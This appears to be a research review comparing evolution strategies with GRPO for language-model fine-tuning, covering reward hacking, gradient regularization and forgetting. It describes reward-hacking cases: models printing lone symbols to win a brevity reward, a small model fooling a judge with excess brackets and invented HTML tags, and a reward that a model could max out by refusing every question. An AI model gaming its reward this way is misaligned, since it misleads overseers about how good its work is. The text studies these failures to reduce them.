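*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test on a learned reward model. Its method tunes only a few thousand numbers inside the model's adapters with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its random noise as it learns. The paper compares this method with GRPO, which adjusted all of the adapters' millions of parameters.

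In one experiment, Mistral-7B was trained to be helpful and harmless, once with ESSA and once with GRPO, using a reward model trained on human preferences. ESSA earned a higher reward than GRPO. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training reward, compared the two models' responses to new prompts. It rated ESSA's response better in 12% of comparisons, GRPO's better in 12%, and the two tied in 76%.

The evolution strategy (ES) earned more proxy reward than GRPO, but GPT-4o did not judge its responses to be better. Mild overoptimization could explain this, as could a real improvement too small for GPT-4o to detect, which is plausible because three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The comparison doesn't show whether either model got worse during this stage of training, and it provides no evidence that ES exploited the reward model less than GRPO did.

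A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and a different reward model, with these results:

| | Before | ESSA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average response length | | +19% | +15% |
| Entropy of generated text | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of distinct word pairs | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Relative change in adapter weights | | 2.40 | 4.23 |

Both methods raised the reward. Responses grew slightly longer under ESSA, which could reflect a length bias in the reward model, although some of the longer responses may have been better. On the other measures, ESSA stayed closer to the starting model. For example, GRPO tripled the entropy (randomness) of the model's word choices, while ESSA raised it by about 14%. Korotyshova and colleagues don't report how an outside judge rated the responses in this experiment, so we can't tell which model's responses were better relative to their reward.

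Neither experiment isolates the effect of the optimizer. A model with only a few thousand adjustable numbers may be unable to learn some hacks, whatever method adjusts them. The right control would be to run GRPO on the same small set of numbers. Korotyshova and colleagues did this, but they report the comparison for mathematics, where GRPO reached at most 51.0% on MATH500 and ESSA reached 72.3%. A similar control with a learned reward model would help separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of restricting what it can change.

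### Has anyone repeated the result?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the brevity experiment. Other teams have compared ES with GRPO, but to answer different questions. Abdi and colleagues ran Qiu and colleagues' ES code on more datasets to study how models degrade and how their weights change during training. Ba and colleagues studied forgetting, the choice of training settings, and the range of problems a model can solve. Dailey and colleagues, from the original lab, used Sudoku and Countdown to investigate how ES makes progress.

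No one appears to have tested ES while tracking both a proxy and a gold reward model throughout training, as Gao and colleagues did for PPO, or on coding tasks where the model can tamper with the tests. The forum post suggested trying ES in a reward-hacking environment from OpenAI. One commenter doubted that ES would help much, arguing that evolutionary methods generally hack as much as reinforcement learning does.

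The original experiment should be easy to repeat, since it needs only two prompts, an open model with 7 billion parameters and Qiu and colleagues' published code. Twenty or more runs per method would give a much better estimate of how often each one hacks. Scoring the eight answers for correctness and reporting the rewards of hacked runs as well as the others would settle most of the doubts about the comparison. A natural next step would be to compare the methods on *Countdown-Code*, which measures hacking exactly.

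## Is there a good reason for evolution strategies to hack less?

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for why none of their ES runs hacked the brevity reward. The first is that reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, which gives it more chances to find a hack. The second is that ES needs a whole neighbourhood of similar models to score well, and the models near a hacked one usually score badly. Each explanation could be right for some hacks, but the brevity experiment didn't test either.

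### Randomness at every token

GRPO samples every token at random, so a single unlikely token can be enough to produce a hack. Suppose the starting model answers "3 + 5" with a lone symbol once in 10,000 attempts. GRPO sampled 30,000 responses per prompt in the brevity experiment, so it would sample about three such answers even if training never made them more likely. If the other 29 responses in the group are long and earn the same reward, the symbol gets an advantage of about 5.4, which strongly reinforces it. A lone "8" would get the same advantage. Whether the policy learns to print the symbol or the "8" may depend on which it samples first. That would explain why some GRPO runs hacked and others with the same settings didn't.

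The perturbed models in ES used greedy decoding, so a symbol with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear only if the noise made it the most likely token. ES can therefore find even a possible hack only if it is the greedy output of some perturbed model.

Much of this protection comes from greedy decoding, which is a separate choice from using ES. If the perturbed models sampled their tokens, they would produce rare symbols too. Qiu and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of greedy decoding from the effect of ES.

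The explanation also applies only to hacks that a few tokens can trigger. Tampering with a test file takes many tokens in the right order, and token-level randomness is a poor way to find such a sequence. Noise that stays fixed for a whole response might even work better. If a perturbation makes a trick more likely, the perturbed model will tend to use it on every prompt, so its average reward will stand out from the rest of the population.

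Qiu and colleagues add that token-level randomness makes the gradient estimate less reliable, especially for long responses and for policies that already put nearly all their probability on one token at each step. This unreliability could well explain why GRPO's results varied so much between runs. Qiu and colleagues also link it to hacking, but random errors should push the policy towards an honest answer as often as towards an equally rewarded hack.

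### Averaging over neighbouring models

The second explanation is that ES maximises the average reward of a distribution of models around the current one, so a high reward that disappears when the parameters change slightly adds little to that average.

A one-dimensional example makes the argument precise. Suppose the reward depends on a single parameter θ and has a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w:

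R(θ) = h · exp(−θ² / 2w²).

Averaging this over normal noise with standard deviation σ gives another bell-shaped peak. Its width is √(w² + σ²), and its height is

h · w / √(w² + σ²).

Here are an honest solution with a reward of 1 and several possible hacks:

| Peak | Height | Width | Height after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 10σ | 1.00 |
| Very narrow hack | 5 | 0.1σ | 0.50 |
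| Narrow hack | 5 | 0.2σ | 0.98 |
| Wider hack | 5 | σ | 3.54 |
| Hack with no extra reward | 1 | σ | 0.71 |

The hack that earns five times the honest reward loses to the honest solution only if it is narrower than about a fifth of σ. At a width of σ, it wins easily. The last row resembles the brevity experiment, in which "#" and "8" earn the same reward, so the honest peak would be higher after averaging even if it were only modestly wider. The averaging argument is therefore strongest for hacks that earn nothing extra and weakest for those that earn much more, which designers have most reason to fear.

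A language model has billions of parameters, and the reductions multiply across all the directions in which a peak is narrow. The hack with width σ keeps a height of 3.54 if it is narrow in one direction, but 0.88 if it is equally narrow in five. Honest peaks also shrink. A peak three times as wide as σ loses 5% of its height if it has that width in one direction, and 93% if it has that width in 50. The outcome depends on how many parameters must be set precisely for each solution, and nobody has measured that for hacks.

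Averaging also widens a narrow peak. The very narrow hack in the table spreads to about ten times its original width, so ES can detect it from parameter values where the ordinary slope is almost zero. If nothing better is nearby, ES could climb towards a hack that a gradient method would have missed.

### Two objections

In the forum discussion of the ES results, one reader objected that ES just estimates the gradient of the expected reward and follows it, as reinforcement learning does. On this view, ES might be more efficient or more stable, but there is no reason to expect it to hack less.

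*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) supports the objection only for small perturbations. It compares the ES estimate with a finite-difference estimate, which uses the difference between each perturbed model's reward and the current model's. The gap between the two is random error that shrinks with the square root of the population size. Because both estimates use perturbations of the same size, σ, the proof shows that subtracting the current model's reward makes no difference in a large population, but not that large perturbations measure the slope at the current model. As Ba and colleagues state, the ES estimate averages to the gradient of the smoothed reward, which matches that slope only when σ is small enough for smoothing not to matter.

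The σ of 0.001 in these experiments does not seem that small. If the reward were linear over the range of the noise, about half of the perturbed models would score higher than the current one. At one stage of Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, none of the 30 did, so the noise was large enough to significantly damage the models' performance. However, a drop in reward shared by all the perturbed models does not affect the ES update, so this damage discourages hacking only if it is greater near hacks than near honest solutions.

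The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nothing shows that hacks are more fragile. A response is a hack because the designers didn't want it, and there is no obvious reason why their wishes should match the shape of the reward in parameter space. This point comes from the same forum discussion.

Some hacks probably withstand parameter noise better than honest solutions do. Li and colleagues' negative-answer trick, for example, worked on every problem. Suppose that without noise an honest model earns a reward of 0.9 and a model using such a trick earns 0.8. If noise lowers the honest model's reward to 0.7 and leaves the other model's at 0.8, ES will favor the trick.

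The symbol outputs in the brevity experiment may also be robust to small perturbations. If a perturbation makes a model print "%" instead of "#", it loses no reward, because the length is the same. It loses reward only if it starts writing at length, which is also true of a model that gives short correct answers. There is no obvious reason why perturbed versions of the hacked model should score worse than perturbed versions of the correct one.

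Standardising the rewards limits how far a single perturbed model can pull the search towards a hack, even if the hack earns an enormous reward. At the usual settings (30 models, σ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005), such an outlier moves the parameters only about 9% of the way towards the hacked model. Whether the next population finds the hack again depends on how broad the hack is in parameter space.

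### What the robot experiment measured

In their impact statement, Qiu and colleagues cite *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that ES is inherently less prone to reward hacking. That paper is about robustness to parameter noise.

Lehman and colleagues trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO (a policy-gradient method). They compared ten networks from each method that walked about equally well. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each network, with the same noise level (σ = 0.02) that ES had used in training, and scored robustness as the median reward of the copies divided by the reward of the original. ES networks scored significantly higher than the others.

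This supports half of the neighbourhood explanation by showing that ES can find solutions that tolerate noise when another method finds fragile ones. The experiment did not test the other half, that hacks are fragile, because it had one reward for walking and no separate measure of whether the robot walked as its designers wanted. Lehman and colleagues left open whether robustness to parameter noise has other benefits.

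Their two-parameter examples also show how averaging can go wrong. One reward landscape was a hill with a small crater of zero reward at the top. With a large σ, ES centred its cloud on the crater, because most of the perturbed models landed on the high ground around it. A developer normally deploys the model at the centre, which here was the worst one nearby. In another landscape, the reward rose along a narrowing path, and ES with a large σ stopped partway. For the same reason, ES could fail to reach an honest solution that needs precise parameters.

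### Does reinforcement learning hack less in flat regions?

The best evidence that some hacks are fragile comes from reinforcement learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, and that training should therefore favor flat regions.

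Their theory assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so similar responses deserve similar scores. If the proxy gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Suppose the true rewards of such a pair differ by at most D, while the proxy's scores differ by more than K, which is larger than D. With s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the preference formula from reward-model training, the proxy's average error in predicting preferences exceeds that of a perfect reward by at least

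2 · (s(K) − s(D))² · (share of such pairs).

If D is 0.5, K is 3 and a tenth of the policy's response pairs are like this, the excess is at least 0.02, on a scale where random guessing gives a total error of 0.69. The theory links sharp peaks in parameter space to such pairs, but only for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise. Language models choose from discrete tokens, so the theory is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee.

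The method, gradient regularization, maximises J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖², where J is the average proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is its steepness and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program estimates the penalty's effect by taking a tiny step along the gradient and measuring how much the gradient changes. The penalty is related to the averaging in ES, but it discourages steep climbs without lowering narrow peaks as averaging does, because the slope is zero at the top of any peak, however narrow.

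Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two kinds of task. For open-ended instructions, a reward model supplied the reward, and the table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference responses. For school mathematics, either a rule or a small language model acting as a judge supplied the reward, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task and reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
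|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Mathematics, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

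The clearest hacking occurred with the judge, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Without a penalty, the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose while accuracy fell, and the gradient became steeper as the hacking began. Gradient regularization prevented the hacking and gave the highest accuracy, so it did more than slow down learning.

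The comparison with the KL penalty is less decisive, because a better penalty might have closed some of the gap. The researchers tuned β for the instruction task but not for mathematics. They also put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO normally does, but Shah and colleagues got better models by putting it in the reward.

They also measured sharpness directly, which is more relevant to the question about ES. At intervals during training on Reddit summaries, they randomly perturbed 32 copies of a 1-billion-parameter policy and took the largest drop in proxy reward as the sharpness. They treated the preferences of a larger "gold" reward model as the true ones. Once the reward had levelled off, sharpness, the steepness of the gradient and the proxy's error all fell together. These measures could have fallen together for other reasons, and the experiment did not compare hacked policies with honest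 ones.

### Same target, different result

The summary experiments used reference resets. In theory, resets only weaken the KL penalty, so k stages with coefficient β should end at the same optimum as one stage with β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by comparing β = 0.3 with resets against a constant β of 0.06. When there had been enough resets that the two should be equivalent, the proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

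This is good evidence that the path training takes affects hacking, even when the target and the proxy reward are about the same. It also qualifies the earlier warning about resets, which assumed that every stage reaches its optimum. In a comparison that tuned β separately for each method, resets raised the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. One of the four models tested didn't benefit (82.0% against 82.5%).

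Ackermann and colleagues attribute the reduced hacking to flatness, since the long stages between resets let the policy settle into flatter regions. But they also point out that each reset keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous stage. That could reduce hacking even without flatness, and ES has no equivalent.

### When hacks are as flat as correct answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a case in which gradient regularization failed. In addition to its language-model experiment, the paper studies contextual bandits, small problems in which a policy picks one response from a fixed list for each prompt. There were eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 responses that the verifier rejected. The verifier gave both correct responses and hacks a reward of 1. The researchers calculated every gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise.

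Gradient regularization raised the probability of hacks, as ordinary training did, for both a simple policy and a small neural network. Only methods that also used correctness checks lowered it. In a related test with the simple policy, at a penalty strength of γ = 16, hacks became rarer without any loss of correct responses during an early period that averaged less than a quarter of the short run. No such period occurred at γ = 1 or γ = 4.

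The bandit experiment differs from Ackermann and colleagues' experiments mainly in the kind of mistake in the reward. Their judge gave extra credit for odd formatting, so it scored some responses differently when it shouldn't have, which can create a sharp peak. The bandit verifier failed to distinguish responses that it should have scored differently, which creates no peak. In the extreme case of a verifier that accepts everything, the reward is perfectly flat, and every wrong answer is a hack. The researchers also built the hacks as mirror images of the correct responses, with the same spread, so that neither group had an advantage in flatness.

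Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could even cause hacking if a proxy has flat but wrong maxima, though they didn't observe this in their experiments.

The brevity reward made the second kind of mistake, because it scored "#" and "8" equally. The evidence from the fooled judge therefore gives little reason to think that flatness kept the ES models from printing symbols. Greedy decoding is a better candidate explanation, because it keeps rare symbols from appearing during the search. Flatness is more likely to help against a learned reward model or judge with erratic scores, but nobody has yet shown that ES hacks less in that setting.

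### Testing the neighbourhood explanation

Qiu and colleagues say that their smoothing hypothesis still needs direct evidence. The most informative test would be to take hacked and unhacked models with similar proxy rewards, add noise at the σ that ES uses, and calculate Lehman and colleagues' robustness score for each. If the hacked models consistently keep a smaller share of their reward than the unhacked ones, the hypothesis is plausible. If they keep as much or more, it is wrong for that kind of hack.

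The hacked and honest models should come from the same training method. ES may make any model more robust, so comparing hacked GRPO models with honest ES models would mix the effect of hacking with that of the optimizer. The brevity experiment would be a good place to start because it needs little compute. Thirty noisy copies of each model, answering the eight test questions 20 times each, would produce only 4,800 short responses.

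A more direct test would start ES from a model that already hacks and vary σ. If the explanation is right, the hack should disappear when σ is large and persist when σ is small. Qiu and colleagues' smallest σ, 0.0005, produced no hacks either, but those runs started from an honest model and earned less reward. To test the token explanation, researchers could let the perturbed models sample tokens during ES training. If symbols then appeared, greedy decoding would explain much of the difference.

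## Do evolution strategies keep the model closer to where it started?

In the brevity experiment, ES earned about as much reward as GRPO with less KL divergence from the starting model. Other teams have since found that ES moves a model's parameters much further than GRPO, and that it can make the model worse at tasks outside its training. These results are compatible because a large change in the parameters doesn't always cause a large change in behaviour.

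### Distance in parameters and distance in behaviour

To measure distance in parameters, researchers square the change in every parameter, add up the squares and take the square root. KL divergence measures distance in behaviour. For a small parameter change δ, an approximation that Ba and colleagues use in their analysis of ES connects the two:

D_KL(π_{θ+δ} ‖ π_θ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's response probabilities are to changes in each direction. For a step along a single direction, the KL divergence is half the step's squared length times the Fisher information in that direction.

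This approximation is close for the earlier choice between two equally likely tokens. If the only parameter is the log-odds of one token, the Fisher information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raising that token's probability to 60% changes the log-odds by 0.405, so the approximation gives ½ × 0.405² × 0.25 ≈ 0.021 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.020.

Suppose a model has one direction with a Fisher information of 100 and another with 0.001. A step of 0.1 in the first direction adds 0.5 nats of KL divergence. A step of 10 in the second is a hundred times as long but adds only 0.05 nats.

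The Fisher information also depends on the prompts. Moving the weights in a given direction may hardly affect a model's answers to arithmetic puzzles but change its answers about chemistry. A low KL divergence on the training prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a low one on other prompts.

### Forgetting after training on Countdown

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and tested it throughout training on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The ES model was close to its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 iterations. Its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that, to about 10% below its peak, while the GRPO model's held steady.

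After 500 iterations, ES had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the parameters almost unchanged, whereas ES changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues suggest that these large, widespread changes caused the forgetting.

However, their GRPO runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and their ES runs had none, so the runs differed in both objective and optimizer. They also measured forgetting with only one training task and one other test.

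### The same comparison without a KL penalty

Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each task had 200 training examples, and ES ran for 100 iterations per task. ES still moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did.

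The KL divergences were much closer. This table gives the divergence from the starting model after training on Countdown alone, in nats, averaged over three random seeds:

| Prompts | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (the trained task) | 0.206 | 0.376 |
| Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| Chemistry | 0.132 | 0.040 |
| BoolQ | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| Average of the four | 0.133 | 0.129 |

On the trained task, ES changed the model's behaviour about half as much as GRPO, which agrees with the brevity experiment. ES also reached a higher Countdown accuracy in these runs, so its smaller change wasn't the result of learning less. But on the chemistry and BoolQ prompts, ES changed behaviour about three times as much as GRPO. Averaged over all four sets of prompts, the two methods changed behaviour by almost the same amount.

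Over the whole sequence of tasks, the average drift on the other three tasks was 0.53 times the drift on the trained task for ES and 0.23 times for GRPO. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.41 and 0.11, so with three seeds the difference is slightly more than one standard error. GRPO could also drift badly on other tasks, as when training on chemistry shifted its BoolQ responses by 4.4 nats with one seed.

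Part of the difference may come from how much each method learned. Training on mathematics shifted the chemistry responses by a median of 0.31 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO, but it raised mathematics accuracy by 6.5 points under ES and only 2.5 under GRPO. ES also used about 3.7 times as much computation. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B trained on Countdown, however, ES drifted less than GRPO on both chemistry and BoolQ.

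The accuracy results are clearer evidence of forgetting. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the ES model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. The ES model also lost some of what it had learned on Countdown, an earlier task in the sequence. Its accuracy there fell from 74.5% to 64.9% during the three later tasks, though this varied a lot between seeds, while the GRPO model's rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. With Llama, accuracy dropped from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and improved slightly under GRPO. GRPO was run without a KL penalty here, so a penalty can't explain why it forgot less.

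On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The test has only 541 prompts, so changes of this size could be noise.

### A random walk through the parameters

Hoy and colleagues explain the long distances under ES as a random walk. Consider a parameter that has no effect on the reward. Each iteration still changes it by

α · (1/N) · Σ Z_n ε_n,

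where Z_n is the z-score of perturbed model n and ε_n is that model's noise on this parameter. The noise is unrelated to the z-scores, so the change averages zero, but in any one iteration it is almost never exactly zero.

Each ε_n has a variance of 1, and the squares of the N z-scores always add up to N. The variance of the change is therefore (α²/N²) · N = α²/N. Over T iterations, the independent changes build up to a variance of α²T/N. Adding this up over all d parameters gives the expected squared distance from the starting model:

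α²Td/N.

For the first task, α was 0.00075, T was 100, d was 4.02 billion and N was 30. The expected squared distance is then about 7,540, which corresponds to a distance of 86.8. The same calculation works for the later tasks:

| After training on | Total ES iterations | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
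| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula assumes that no parameter affects the reward, and it has no constants fitted to the data. The close match means that nearly all of the movement is unrelated to the task. In longer runs of 500 iterations, the squared distance grew at a nearly constant rate, 3.6% slower than predicted for Qwen and 2.4% faster for Llama. GRPO's distance levelled off within about 50 steps.

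The formula may also explain why Abdi and colleagues found a ratio of about a thousand instead of a hundred. For their ES settings and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it predicts a distance of about 80 after 500 iterations, close to the 87 in Hoy and colleagues' first task. Most of the difference between the ratios would then come from how far GRPO moved the model, which depends on its learning rate and number of steps.

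A distance of 87 across 4 billion parameters means a typical change of 0.0014 in each. That is slightly less than the noise scale σ of 0.0015, so after 100 iterations the trained model is about as far from the starting model as each perturbed model is from the one being trained. Random changes of this size can do harm, since perturbed models often score worse than the original. ES tends to correct random movement that hurts the trained task, because perturbed models that undo the damage score better, but nothing in the reward corrects movement that hurts only other tasks.

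Hoy and colleagues also moved models progressively further along the direction of each method's update. Along the ES direction, accuracy on MMLU and IFEval fell much as it did along a random direction. It fell faster along the GRPO direction over the same distance, but GRPO moves the model a much shorter distance. Although the two directions were almost perpendicular, models partway between the final ES and GRPO models performed about as well on the trained tasks as the final models did.

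### Does the extra movement cause forgetting?

Ba and colleagues doubt that evolution strategies (ES) keep the model closer to where it started. In their experiments, ES moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. They then undid the smallest changes and tested the models again. Llama-3.2-3B had scored 77.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before training and 81.7% after. Undoing every change of up to 0.001, which was 78% of the changes, only lowered accuracy to 81.6%. Undoing those of up to 0.0015, or 93% of the changes, lowered it to 78.4% and removed most of the gain.

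This shows that most of the parameter changes ES makes are unnecessary for accuracy on the trained task. It is weaker evidence about how far ES moves the model, because small changes add little to that distance. Resetting 78% of the Llama model's parameters still left it 83% as far from the starting model as before. The test measured accuracy only on the trained task, so it doesn't show which changes affect other abilities.

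Their tests on other tasks bear more directly on forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on a harder set of mathematics problems. The table gives the average change in percentage points on tasks outside the training, such as science questions and programming:

| Model | One response, ES | One response, GRPO | At least one of 32 correct, ES | At least one of 32 correct, GRPO |
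|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.1 | +2.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Neither method caused broad forgetting. GRPO did better with a single response, and ES did better with 32. Ba and colleagues conclude that the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' experiment probably came from overfitting, since that experiment used only 200 training examples.

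But they didn't vary the size of the training set, and their ES runs also used a smaller learning rate. The random-walk formula gives a typical parameter change of about 0.0007 in their GSM8K runs and 0.0020 in Abdi and colleagues' run. Less drift could explain the difference just as well as more data could.

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, provide a better test. They come from Cognizant AI Lab, where the original ES work took place. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 200 Countdown examples with three population sizes. These are the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs:

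| Population | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 ± 0.3 | −5.2 ± 4.7 |
| 128 | +48.6 ± 0.9 | −0.6 ± 1.9 |
| 256 | +48.4 ± 1.1 | +0.3 ± 1.8 |

Larger populations learned slightly more and forgot less. The random walk easily explains this, since increasing the population from 30 to 128 should roughly halve the distance it covers. Overfitting to a small training set doesn't explain it as easily, because the training set stayed the same. However, there were only three runs, and the results varied considerably at a population of 30.

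Forgetting also fluctuated during training. In one Countdown run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 iterations and returned to its original level by the end. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore prefer to call forgetting "performance drift". The recovery suggests that the model hadn't permanently lost the ability, but with a random walk, accuracy could still be low when training stops.

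The amount of forgetting also depended on the training task. After ES training on GSM8K or on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, average accuracy on other tasks did not fall markedly. GRPO caused considerable forgetting when the training task was ProofWriter, even with a KL penalty. Across all settings, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES with a population of 30 and +0.3 for GRPO.

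### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. They argue that many policies can solve a new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model because it learns from the model's own responses.

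Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar relationship. They trained five models for safety and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with a wide range of settings. The models' safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, with smaller drops in larger models.

KL divergence on the new task predicts performance on other tasks less reliably when comparing ES with GRPO. After Countdown training in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the GRPO model had nearly twice the ES model's KL divergence on that task, but both scored 77.0% on MMLU. Abdi and colleagues found that HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL divergence rose under ES, but saw no such pattern under GRPO. KL divergence measured on the new task can't detect a random walk that mainly affects other prompts. Equal KL divergences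 also don't mean the same thing for different methods, as Gao and colleagues warned about comparing PPO with best-of-n.

KL divergence on the other task's own prompts is more informative. *TMS* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, proves that if a task's scores run from 0 to 1, the average score can't change by more than the average of √(2 · KL) over that task's prompts. The proof relies on Pinsker's inequality, which gives a limit half as large, √(KL/2). Even the smaller limit is loose. Training on Countdown with ES produced a divergence of roughly 0.13 nats on BoolQ. A divergence of that size on every prompt would allow accuracy to change by 25 points, but it changed by about half a point.

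*Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. According to Hoy and colleagues, it found that GRPO may retain old abilities mainly because it trains on the policy's own responses, rather than because of its KL penalty or the way it calculates advantages. Hoy and colleagues' results fit this, since GRPO forgot little without the KL penalty.

Training on a model's own responses can't be enough to keep it close to where it started, though, because ES also scores each perturbed model on its own responses and still drifts more than GRPO. The difference may come from how the two methods use those responses. GRPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, while ES adds random noise to every parameter along with the useful change.

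### How could ES limit its drift?

The simplest way to limit forgetting is to stop training earlier. When Hoy and colleagues ran ES for 300 iterations per task, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply, so they settled on 100. The shorter runs learned less, especially on chemistry, where accuracy reached 68.1% instead of 76.5%. A larger population avoids this trade-off, but increasing it from 30 to 256 takes more than eight times as many model evaluations per iteration.

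Schweighofer and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation, Anchored Weight Decay, which pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. The simplest way to do this is to subtract λ(θ − θ₀) from each update, where θ₀ is the starting model and λ is a small number. The random walk's distance from the start then levels off at about what it would otherwise reach after 1/(2λ) iterations. With λ = 0.005, for example, the distance would never grow much beyond that of an ordinary run of 100 iterations.

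In their experiments, Anchored Weight Decay stabilised accuracy on other tasks while preserving accuracy on the trained task. It helped about as much as using a large population, but required much less computation.

This addresses forgetting, but it would not necessarily reduce reward hacking. Random movement has no consistent direction, so a weak pull is enough to contain it. If a hack raises the reward, training pushes the model in the same direction at every iteration, just as it does for useful learning. A pull weak enough to allow the learning would probably allow the hack too.

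Subtracting a KL penalty from each perturbed model's reward would limit changes in behaviour instead of parameters. The noise makes every perturbed model diverge somewhat, but this hardly affects the search. If δ is the distance already travelled from the reference model, the approximation from the start of this section gives an average divergence over the noise of

½ δᵀFδ + ½ σ² · (sum of the diagonal entries of F).

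To this approximation, the second term doesn't depend on δ, so only the first term affects the search. That term is the same penalty that would apply under GRPO.

Adding a KL penalty to ES has practical complications. KL divergence is an average over sampled responses, but ES often uses greedy decoding, as it did in the brevity experiment. The perturbed models could sample instead, as they did in Ba and colleagues' run on harder mathematics problems, or the program could compare the two models' full next-token probabilities at each position in the greedy response. Standardising the scores also changes the effect of β. Once all the perturbed models get the same reward, their scores differ only because of KL divergence, and standardising turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized step back towards the reference model.

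A KL penalty on the training prompts wouldn't directly restrain drift on other tasks, and it may not prevent forgetting. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested a KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions. A weak penalty left forgetting almost unchanged, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring the lost abilities. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got a better balance between learning and retention in reinforcement learning by applying the penalty only to the distribution of correct responses.

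With ES, the program could measure KL divergence on varied prompts from outside the training task. This would give the search some information about damage outside that task, although 30 scores per iteration provide little information about billions of parameters. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on fine-tuning a language model using ES with a KL term in the reward.

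## Do other optimizers differ in how much they hack?

Researchers have also compared GRPO with other reinforcement-learning algorithms, and have compared reinforcement learning with search methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. The amount of hacking varied a lot between methods. But the methods that led to less hacking often raised the proxy reward less, which makes it hard to tell resistance to hacking from weak optimization.

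### Three algorithms and one exploitable sentence

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on a mixture of harmless and risky questions. A good model would answer the harmless ones and refuse the risky ones, but the reward used the same rule for both. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Responses longer than 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. A model could therefore earn the top reward by refusing every question with that exact sentence.

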